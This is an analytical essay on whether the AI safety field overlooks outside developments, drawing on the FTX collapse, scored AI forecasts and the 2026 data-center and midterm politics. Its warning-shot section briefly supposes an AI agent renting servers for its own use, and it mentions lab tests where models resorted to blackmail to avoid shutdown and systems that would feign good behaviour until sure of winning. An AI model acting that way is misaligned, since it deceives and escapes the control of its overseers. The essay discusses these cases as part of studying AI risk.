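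Bankman-Fried and his associates had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations, according to *How FTX's collapse impacts AI*, which summarizes New York Times reporting. Most of this was a $500 million investment in Anthropic. Grants for AI safety were much smaller. The FTX Future Fund, the company's charitable arm, opened in February 2022 and had given about $20 million to AI safety projects by June, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*.

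The warnings concerned Alameda Research, the trading firm that Bankman-Fried started in 2017 with money and staff from effective altruism. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, published in March 2023, describes how the rest of the management team confronted him in April 2018 and asked him to resign. In a document they had prepared, they accused him of gross negligence and of misreporting numbers, and wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." He refused to resign, and the four other managers left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

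According to TIME's sources, Alameda co-founder Tara Mac Aulay and others took their concerns that year to Will MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism; Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy; and Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund. The sources said the concerns were played down as ordinary startup quarrels or one person's word against another's. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing an investigation then under way, and Karnofsky did not respond. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* had reported on the debate soon after the collapse.

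Some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of disputes from her time running the Centre for Effective Altruism. Others kept quiet. An early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's influence and his friendship with MacAskill discouraged people who hoped to work for the movement from speaking out. A great deal of money was also at stake, as the Future Fund gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in less than nine months of 2022.

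Nobody had warned of the fraud itself, though. None of the people who complained in 2018 and 2019 told TIME that they had reported a specific crime or foreseen anything on that scale. A former Alameda employee points out in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that the employees who quit in 2018 left before FTX existed, so they had no first-hand knowledge of what it later did with customers' deposits.

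### What the inquiries found and what grantees lost

Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and about a dozen other projects, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its ties to FTX. *EV updates* (Robinson, 2023) reports that Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. The firm's lead investigator added that, according to trial testimony, only Bankman-Fried and three colleagues had known.

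The Charity Commission, the British charity regulator, also investigated. Its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that two trustees of the UK charity also had roles in FTX's philanthropy, so it was sometimes unclear whom they were acting for. Until October 2022 the charity did not require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest. The commission found no evidence that this had led to wrongdoing and concluded that the trustees had acted quickly after FTX collapsed.

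Neither inquiry has published findings on what leaders did about the 2018 warnings. Effective Ventures has kept the details of the Mintz investigation private, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. Zachary Robinson, who took over the American charity in January 2023, admits to weak management in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*. In mid-2022 the two charities shared one in-house lawyer, who had just started, and neither had a chief executive. Their boards had discussed reforms but made few of them. After the collapse, Effective Ventures began checking the background of every large donor and gave whistleblowers more protection.

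Effective Ventures repaid all $26.8 million it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Other grantees never got what they had been promised. The Future Fund's staff resigned and said they could not honor many of their commitments. Some academics had to abandon their doctorates, according to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*.

### Cowen's inference and the replies

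In November 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about existential risk* that hardly anyone connected with the Future Fund had seen the threat to the fund's own existence, though they could not have been closer to it. He therefore doubted their ability to predict existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), which involve systems "far more complex and also far more distant". He preferred investing in talented people and good institutions to refining such predictions.

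Defenders of the Future Fund replied that professional investors had missed the fraud too. Venture capital firms such as Sequoia Capital had their own money at stake and employed staff to examine companies. If nearly everyone missed the fraud, missing it is weak evidence about anyone's skill. Suppose 90% of good forecasters and 95% of poor ones would have missed it. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the fund's staff were good forecasters should lower that only to about 49%.

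Another reply was that the two kinds of forecast have little in common, so people who failed to spot a dishonest donor may still be right about whether AI might escape human control. Spotting the donor requires reading accounts and talking to former employees, whereas the AI forecast depends on understanding how AI systems learn and what they can do.

Both replies are good answers to Cowen's argument if it is only about detecting fraud. But the Future Fund could have failed without any fraud. It depended on one young company in a volatile industry, and cryptocurrency prices had already crashed in the spring of 2022. Anyone who asked what would happen to grantees if FTX failed could have seen the danger without knowing anything about its accounts.

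The comparison with investors also works less well for the leaders TIME named. According to TIME, former insiders had told them directly that Bankman-Fried was dishonest. That justified simple precautions, such as checking on him before taking his money or declining to vouch for him, even if it was not enough to accuse him of a crime. MacAskill replied "Very much so!" when Elon Musk asked him by text message in 2022 whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried.

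Cowen's inference is therefore too broad. FTX's collapse is weak evidence about whether AI safety researchers understand AI, and most of them had probably never heard the complaints about Alameda. It is much stronger evidence that the institutions around them handled bad news about a donor poorly, which supports Cowen's preference for investing in good institutions. Many safety groups still depend on a few donors and on good relations with AI companies. A junior employee with doubts about one of those donors or companies would have much the same reasons to keep quiet as people at Alameda did.

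### Would anyone recognize a warning shot?

Some people in AI safety expect governments to do little until there is a "warning shot", an AI accident bad enough to make them act but not so bad that it is too late. Warning shots now look more plausible than they did in early writing on the subject, which tended to assume there would be none because a dangerous system would behave well until it was sure of winning. Companies replace their models often, so a system with bad aims might act early and clumsily before its developers retrained it. Models are also much better at some tasks than others, so such a system might overestimate its chances.

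But a warning shot works only if people recognize it. Suppose an AI agent that handles a company's payments starts renting servers for its own use. The company might call it a software bug, the developer might blame the company's instructions, and a security firm might suspect hackers. Such explanations would usually be right, just as Hamas really had used the earlier SIM cards for exercises. A long run of minor incidents could make a serious one harder to recognize, because people would be used to explaining them away.

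Leaders may also demand too much certainty. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that much stronger action on AI may eventually be justified, but that it will depend on stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" and enough detail to write good rules. The need for detail is reasonable, but by the time a danger is plainly imminent, there may be little time left to pass a law. By Copple's reasoning, governments should decide in advance what to do on weaker evidence. A requirement to report accidents, for example, would be a small burden and would help people judge the next accident.

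The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik on October 4, 1957, shows how persuasive a single event can be. Americans had vaguely known about Soviet nuclear bombs and a long-range missile test that August, but those facts had made little impression. An American admiral dismissed Sputnik as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch", but the public was alarmed. Congress passed a major education act within a year, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled.

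People could track Sputnik overhead, and everybody knew who had launched it. An AI accident may be visible without having a clear cause, as when a power grid fails and nobody can tell whether the AI system that ran it was at fault. The cause is clearer in laboratory tests, where researchers have shown models resorting to blackmail to avoid being shut down. But these tests are easy to dismiss as artificial because they harmed nobody. The most persuasive accident would do visible harm and leave records showing that the system had acted against its instructions.

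Those records would have to survive, and someone other than the developer would need the right to read them. AI safety researchers have predicted such an accident for years, so if they announced the findings, skeptics could say that they would see one anywhere. The findings would be more convincing if they came from an accident investigator or an insurer with no stake in the argument, or from a company admitting a fault in its own product.

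Even a convincing warning shot could make governments less cautious. Americans responded to Sputnik by trying to overtake the Soviet Union, and a government that blamed an AI accident on a foreign rival might speed up its own program. Advocates of caution would need a specific proposal ready. It could start with a step modest enough to take while the cause was still in dispute, such as suspending the system involved until investigators had read its logs.

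## Scored forecasts of AI progress and of its social effects

The intelligence failures in Iran and Israel suggest how AI safety organizations might miss outside developments, but they can't show whether this happens. Forecasts test this more directly. If people in the field pay too little attention to the world outside the models, they should predict revenue or public opinion less accurately than they predict AI capabilities. Many of them have published numerical forecasts, some of which are now old enough to score.

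### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The best test so far is a survey by AI Digest (2025), a website that follows AI's progress. Between November 30, 2024, and January 20, 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. They seem to resemble the AI safety field, though they were not a random sample of it, since most found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. In Epoch AI's analysis of the results, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

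Five of the 11 questions were about benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems, and a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix problems in real software, Cybench tests hacking, OSWorld tests simple tasks on a computer, and FrontierMath tests very hard mathematics.

Two more questions were about the world outside the models. One asked for the combined annualized revenue (a month's revenue times 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The other asked what share of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem in a Gallup poll.

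| Question | Value given or known at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Technology as top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median respondent was about right on most of the benchmarks, but expected roughly half the revenue the companies reached and three times as much public concern as Gallup found. The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored 24% on the test. Forecasts made before the announcement were far too low, those made afterward were somewhat too high, and the errors mostly canceled out.

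The other four questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in each of four areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. On the weapons question, many respondents had doubted that a model could give useful help to someone with only basic training in biology. AI Digest at first expected to leave that question unresolved because OpenAI rewrote its rating system in April 2025. The new system no longer included the fourth area, persuasion.

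### How much the errors prove

Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting point. AI Digest told respondents that the three companies' annualized revenue was $4.7 billion, but that total used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. The true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

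Respondents were also too confident about revenue. Some of them gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of these ranges contained it for revenue, compared with between 70% and 87% for the five benchmarks.

The error about public concern is easier to excuse. Respondents expected AI to become as common an answer as education or crime, each of which about 2% of Americans named as the top problem in April 2025. They were wrong by only 1.4 percentage points, and 73% of their ranges contained the outcome, slightly more than on Cybench. Gallup's question can also miss concern about AI, because it measures only what people name as the top problem. Someone who worries about AI may worry more about prices, and someone angry about a data center may name the cost of electricity.

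Errors in benchmark forecasts are hard to compare with errors in revenue forecasts, because most benchmark scores can't go above 100% and revenue has no ceiling. One way to compare them is to calculate how much of the actual change people predicted. The median respondent predicted 44% of the rise in revenue and 57% of the rise on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, measured from the starting values AI Digest provided. By this measure, the forecast for hacking was not much better than the forecast for revenue.

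The Cybench error also came partly from misjudging what AI companies would do. Many respondents who explained their reasoning thought the companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because the scores would invite scrutiny, but the companies published them. Even a question about a technical test can depend on what businesses think is in their interest.

Epoch AI's analysis suggests that people who work on a technology tend to exaggerate how much it matters to everyone else. That would explain why the forecasters expected too much public concern, but not why they expected too little revenue. Both errors could also be due to chance, since there was only one question on each subject and one year of results. Participants in an earlier forecasting tournament on Metaculus made the opposite errors, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. They underestimated progress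 on benchmarks and slightly overestimated economic indicators, although the economic error was small enough to be due to chance.

Epoch AI found no clear difference in how well respondents forecast AI benchmarks between those who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later. The first group averaged −0.014 and the second 0.059, on a scale where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 39% of the time. Epoch AI made this comparison only for benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether people who expect AI soon misjudge the public more than others do.

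There is a little evidence that AI safety organizations don't miss warning signs from outside their field. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios of how advanced AI might arrive, is known for expecting it early. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three staff members who were willing to share their forecasting results had finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did especially well on public concern, for which they forecast a slower rise than most respondents did.

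The survey's biggest gap is that it had no comparison group. AI Digest did not put the same questions to pollsters or stock analysts, so the results can't show whether people outside the field would have forecast better. If the analysts had also expected $16 billion, the error would be weak evidence of a blind spot specific to AI safety researchers, as with the fraud at FTX.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

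Ajeya Cotra, who has studied AI timelines for years and now works at METR, came third in the survey. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, because she had submitted her forecasts a week before o3. She had also expected somewhat too much public concern. Her worst forecast was for revenue. She predicted $17 billion, but by her count the companies reached about $30.5 billion.

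Cotra first thought she had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue. Then she realized that the misreading had made no difference, because she had just multiplied the figure AI Digest supplied by a growth rate that seemed reasonable. Her errors contradicted the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be in practice.

In January 2026, Cotra made another forecast. METR measures the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take a human expert, and the best model then succeeded about half the time on tasks that take nearly five hours. Cotra predicted that this length would reach 24 hours by the end of December. In early March, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her software forecasts were much too conservative. METR had already estimated about 12 hours for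 a newer model, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, according to *My reactions to "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)"* (2026).

Cotra had also listed ten tasks, five that she thought AI would probably manage by the end of 2026 and five that she thought it probably would not. In August, she estimated in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. AI systems had finished a Pokémon game and earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. No AI had organized a wedding for 100 guests, which would require negotiating with caterers and photographers and tracking replies. Cotra noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

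One of the survey's best forecasters overestimated AI's abilities in one year and underestimated them in the next. The accuracy of the 2025 benchmark forecasts may not be typical, and the contrast with revenue forecasts could be smaller in a year like 2026. Cotra's forecasts for revenue ($110 billion) and for the share of Americans who name technology as the top problem (2%) run to the end of December, as do the forecasts in AI Digest's 2026 survey.

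### Grading "AI 2027"

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a detailed story in which companies automate their own research and, by the end of 2027, build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The story includes figures for benchmarks, computing power and company finances, as well as scenes about the White House, the Pentagon and China.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, compares the first months of the AI 2027 story with events. For each figure, it estimates how fast the world moved relative to the story. For example, the leading company in the story was worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the story's publication. OpenAI was worth that much in October, six months after publication, so on this measure the world moved at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

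The average across categories was about 65%. At that rate, the events that the story places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the authors averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and they did not want one subject to dominate. The AI Futures Project repeated the exercise in August 2026 with newer data and slightly different methods, and put the pace at 70 to 90%.

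The technical predictions had mixed results. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. Computing power grew about as fast as predicted. Its authors judged that AI was speeding up research less than in the scenario, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the scenario's start.

They forecast revenue more accurately than the survey's respondents did. In the story, the leading company had $18 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. One of the graders later commented on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had since pulled further ahead of the story's figures. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also expected rapid progress, was less cautious about revenue. His 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* forecast $100 billion a year by mid-2026.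 A spring 2026 review, *How did Leopold do*, called this his clearest miss because the best figure so far was $60 billion, though the deadline was still a few months away.

The political forecasts did less well. In the story, China's government starts taking advanced AI seriously in mid-2026, merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority. By August 2026 the authors had seen no sign of this, though they admitted they were not experts on China. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), a review by a forecasting company that had contributed to the project's timelines, also noted China's absence.

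FutureSearch was more impressed by the scenes about the American government. In the story, the Pentagon hires the leading company, and officials later push out people sympathetic to AI safety. In reality, the Pentagon signed a contract with Anthropic in July 2025 and seven months later labeled the whole company a supply chain risk, but a judge blocked the label. These events loosely resemble the story, though a reader who looks for matches in a long story will usually find some. FutureSearch conceded that a story's accuracy is hard to measure.

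In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the authors called their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error. They had relied on a survey question that showed no increase, but AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before, and they wondered whether they should have chosen another measure. A reader commented that the forecast was wrong in spirit too, and that the authors had formed their impression by talking to unusual people who react to every development in AI. One author agreed that readers with no other evidence should trust the survey over his impression, but he suggested other possible measures, such as the number of members of Congress who speak about catastrophic risks from AI.

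He also suggested that they might leave public attention out of the tracking, because it doesn't affect how fast AI advances. That is reasonable for estimating how fast the technology could develop, but less so for predicting what will happen, since voters who notice AI can elect people who restrict it.

Since August, the project's published timelines have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but the forecasters wrote that in practice they "hadn't thought much about this" and that some of them had assumed the opposite. Some of the field's most widely read forecasters had therefore not settled whether their dates took politics into account, which is better evidence of a blind spot than any wrong number in the survey.

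The new policy is at least clear, and a forecast with a stated condition can be very useful. But a planner who wants to know when AI will arrive has to add the effects of regulation, local opposition and financial trouble separately. FutureSearch tried to include some of these effects from the start. In 2025 it expected AI to surpass the best programmers in 2032, several years later than the project's forecast, partly because of commercial incentives and government intervention. It has since moved its forecast to 2031. Nobody can score either approach until AI reaches that level.

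### Where the field was ahead of most institutions

The field's forecasts look much better when compared with other people's. In 2015 effective altruists held a conference panel on the danger of superhuman AI, a few months before OpenAI existed and two years before Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Banks, insurers and most governments were not preparing for such a danger. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, wrote an imagined history of the following five years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander judged that this history could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" account of what had happened by 2025. Alexander helped write "AI 2027", so he was a friendly critic, but few institutions had published anything that would prove as accurate.

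A tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute shows how much this progress surprised skilled outsiders. In 2022 the institute asked 169 people for forecasts about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions whose answers were known by September 2025.

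On four questions about AI's performance, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. The superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts across all 38 questions, so their underestimates of AI don't reflect poor forecasting in general.

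Experts kept underestimating AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. In late 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on a test of difficult programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had together solved three.

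In April and May 2026, LEAP asked for forecasts of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR measured an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, more than double the figure when the survey opened (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). LEAP also asks about hiring, data centers and AI's effect on society, but many of those forecasts run to 2030 or 2040, so they can't yet show whether its experts are better at predicting social effects.

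People in AI safety therefore deserve credit for taking rapid progress seriously when most institutions did not. Anyone who relied on the superforecasters would have been badly unprepared for the models of 2026. But someone can correctly predict how fast AI will advance and still be wrong about what it will do to the world. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-term questions barely correlated with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

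Scoring also leaves out developments that nobody thought to ask about. Nine of AI Digest's 11 questions for 2025 were about what models could do or how dangerous OpenAI rated them. None of the 11 was about electricity prices, elections or local opposition to data centers, so a respondent could have won without considering those subjects.

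## Five outside developments that changed AI's course in 2025 and 2026

AI Digest's survey for 2025 had no questions about elections or data centers, so its scores can't show whether the AI safety field anticipated the political changes of the next two years. Documents written before those changes are better evidence, because hindsight can't have influenced them.

A development counts as foreseen if people in the field described it in print while the outcome was still in doubt. It counts as seen late if they discussed it only after it became news, and as missed if they never discussed it. If they described the danger but did little about it, it counts as seen but not acted on. The standard for "foreseen" is generous. Thousands of people write on the field's forums and somebody has predicted almost everything, so a single post is weak evidence that any organization was ready.

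### AI revenue, data centers and the money to build them

Some of the field's forecasters have predicted AI revenue well. In a 2021 story about the next five years, Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that AI companies would earn enough in 2023 to recover training costs of more than $100 million. OpenAI ended that year with annualized revenue of about $2 billion, as Collier (2026) notes in an interview with him, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

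In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", he forecast that many trillions of dollars would go into chips, data centers and power before the end of the decade, and that American electricity production would grow by tens of percent. Two months later, a study by Epoch AI concluded that AI training could probably keep growing at its recent pace until 2030 if developers were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

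Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to put more than $700 billion into American data centers in 2026 alone, according to PBS's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms*. Professional investors were not obviously better at predicting this spending. The venture capitalist Tunguz predicted that the largest cloud companies would spend more than $125 billion on data centers in 2025, and they spent an estimated $315 to $350 billion. His prediction was technically correct, but a reader who planned around $125 billion would have greatly underestimated the spending.

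Aschenbrenner acted on his forecast. By October 2025 he was running a $1.5 billion hedge fund, according to a Fortune profile (Goldman, 2025). Most people in the field were less confident, and the survey's median respondent expected only about half the revenue that companies reached in 2025.

The financing is harder to judge. In late October 2026, The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* that five large technology companies had committed that sum in future spending, some of it on leases of up to 30 years, and that the boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. Companies in that position depend on the patience of lenders and shareholders. Aschenbrenner had included British railways in the 1840s and American telecommunications in the late 1990s among his precedents for an economy raising such sums. Both show that it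 can be done, but investors in both lost heavily when the booms ended, and those losses matter more for judging whether the spending will last.

The spending gave researchers the computing power for the models of 2026. It also tied AI's progress to the stock market and to local politics, because people live near the data centers. In May 2026, Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* quoted a note in which the investment bank Jefferies told clients that data center setbacks were "sapping confidence" among investors. A forecaster who extrapolated spending from 2024 would have done well until then, but would have learned little about what could stop the spending.

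The field foresaw the growth in revenue and spending, though only a few of its forecasters did so with much confidence. They paid less attention to how the financing might fail, which has not happened so far.

### Washington's turn away from safety, and partway back

President Biden had ordered developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". By the end of June, the British and American governments had dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

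This was easy to predict. Republicans promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, and that month the Center for AI Safety published a newsletter issue on what a Trump administration would mean for AI policy. In October 2024, more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to make the American institute permanent by law before the end of the year. This was a sensible precaution in case a president tried to close it, but Congress did not pass the law.

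How much the change of government altered AI development is less clear. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger widely read in AI safety, argued in *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025) that it had played only a minor role in the companies' safety failures, such as publishing safety documents late. He thought the companies' safety work would have been much the same under Kamala Harris unless she had pushed hard to change it. Nobody can test that, but the companies made those decisions themselves, and most of Biden's requirements had only made them report what they were doing.

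The administration next targeted state law. In October 2025, the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by a venture capital firm, predicted that Trump would issue an unconstitutional order banning state AI legislation. Mowshowitz put the chance at 25%, then lowered his estimate slightly after seeing a prediction market at 19%. In December, Trump signed an order that attacked state laws through lawsuits and pressure on funding but did not ban them outright. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gave its earlier prediction partial credit.

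President Trump's position on AI safety became hard to follow in autumn 2026. On September 14, the Associated Press reported, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On September 29, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. In November, Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". On December 3, according to Reuters, the White House said that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

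Members of Congress went further, and by early December 2026 they had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three has become law.

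It would be unreasonable to expect anyone to have forecast this sequence. Mowshowitz came fairly close in October 2025, when he wrote that people should expect at least one major "vibe shift" before the end of 2026, and that those in power by then would probably not be the same people with the same views. His prediction is too vague to score, but it would have been good advice for an organization about to give up on Washington.

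He also worried that a single industry super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections, might outspend the whole safety field. Instead, *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that by November 6, 2026, super PACs on the safety and populist side had spent $44.4 million on the midterms, compared with $27.9 million from those that favor faster development. All 11 candidates whom the populist groups opposed lost, though some would probably have lost anyway because Democrats won control of Congress in the same election (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*).

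The AI safety field foresaw that Washington would turn away from safety, and tried but failed to protect the American institute. It didn't foresee how Washington would partly reverse course, though by then the field's allies were spending money on the elections. On the whole, the field foresaw the changes in American politics.

### The revolt against data centers

By autumn 2025, local opposition to data centers was easy to find. In August, after weeks of protest over water, the city council in Tucson, Arizona, voted 7 to 0 to reject a data center project linked to Amazon. In November, Georgia voters removed two state utility regulators in elections dominated by power bills, giving each challenger more than 62% of the vote. Fortune (2025) reported that week that some observers were already suggesting data centers could become a populist issue in 2026, although it noted that no exit polls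 showed what had moved voters.

National opinion looked less alarming. In a Heatmap poll in September 2025, 44% of Americans supported data center construction and 42% opposed it, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). In January 2026, the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI ranked only 29th among 39 political issues, but that its importance had risen more than any other issue's in the past year. An analyst who looked only at the ranking would have missed that rise. By August, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building data centers rapidly was a good thing, and only 14% said they would be willing to live near one.

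The best-known early forecast came from Nathan Benaich, who runs the investment firm Air Street Capital. In his firm's *State of AI Report 2025*, published on October 9, Benaich (2025) predicted that "Datacenter NIMBYism" (from "not in my backyard") would sweep the United States and sway some of the 2026 elections. He and his colleagues later explained their reasoning in *AI Infrastructure Is Becoming Local Politics*. They wrote that AI had started to resemble heavy industry, and that once its demand for power shows up in household bills, it matters to people who have never looked at a benchmark. They wrote this after the Georgia elections, so some of it may be hindsight. But they had needed no special access to make the forecast, since the Department of Energy had already warned that data centers might use 9% of the country's electricity by 2030, up from 4% in 2023.

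Benaich's team has graded 69 of its forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 as clear hits. The rest were wrong or partly wrong, so readers had reason to take its October 2025 forecast seriously but not to assume it would come true.

Mowshowitz gave it that kind of attention. He first put the chance at 15%, assuming that opposition would have to swing at least two races for governor, the House or the Senate. He raised this to 25% after a prediction market stood at 41%. He also thought data centers were unlikely to rank very high among voters' concerns.

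That last judgment was wrong. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. It is still hard to say whether the issue decided two major races. Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governorship after calling for a moratorium on data centers, and Keisha Lance Bottoms won Georgia's after calling for a pause in construction. But Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cautions that one issue rarely decides a statewide race, and many voters were angry about prices and the Trump administration. The local votes are clearer evidence. All ten Ohio cities and villages that voted on restrictions backed by a group called Conserve Ohio approved them, several by around 70% or more.

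In 2024, the AI safety organization Epoch AI published a study of four reasonable limits on the growth of training: electricity, chips, data, and delays as information moves through a computer system. The study treated power mainly as a problem of supply and did not list opposition from local voters, who might refuse to have a data center next door.

Some safety advocates knew about the complaints and thought little of them. On February 28, 2026, campaigners for a pause in AI development joined other groups in a march past the offices of several AI companies. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* cites the organizers' estimate of up to 500 people and also mentions a march by 200 people on Virginia's state capital over data centers a month earlier. One of the February marchers, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, wrote in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*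 (2026) that some of the public's other concerns were worth taking seriously but that the one about water was "dumb". The marcher may well be right about the water, but an unjustified complaint can still move votes, and organizations that consider only whether complaints are justified will be surprised by election results.

### Transformer's case for a broader coalition

*The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 essay in Transformer, argues that the movement had deliberately neglected ordinary people's concerns. For years its members worked through researchers, executives and officials they could reach directly. They feared that public attention would start a race to build superintelligence and expected talk of jobs or deepfakes to crowd out discussion of extinction. According to the essay, industry lobbyists, Senator Bernie Sanders and opponents of data centers, among others,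 filled the gap.

The essay proposes a coalition. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing outreach for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that protests over jobs, surveillance, children and data centers address symptoms of a problem that also worries people in AI safety, which is that a few unaccountable companies have too much power. In a 2025 poll by the group Seismic, extinction came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. If that is typical, a movement that talks only about extinction will struggle to win votes.

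Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that he disagrees because he thinks a popular movement would end up dropping extinction, which ought to be the central concern. He also thinks popular demands, such as data center moratoriums, don't necessarily make good policy, and he would rather protect the field's credibility as a source of expertise. The Center for AI Safety faced this kind of risk in 2025, when it parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which Sherman said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording.

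Leicht and McCoy disagree about whether to join the revolt. An organization that follows Leicht's advice can still watch the revolt closely, and Leicht sees a "huge epistemic gap" between people who think they are insiders and everyone else. A coalition would help an organization notice more, since people who attend town meetings to find allies also hear what residents are angry about. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that people in the field seldom try anything without "absolute concrete proof" that it will work. They could not have had such proof before the elections.

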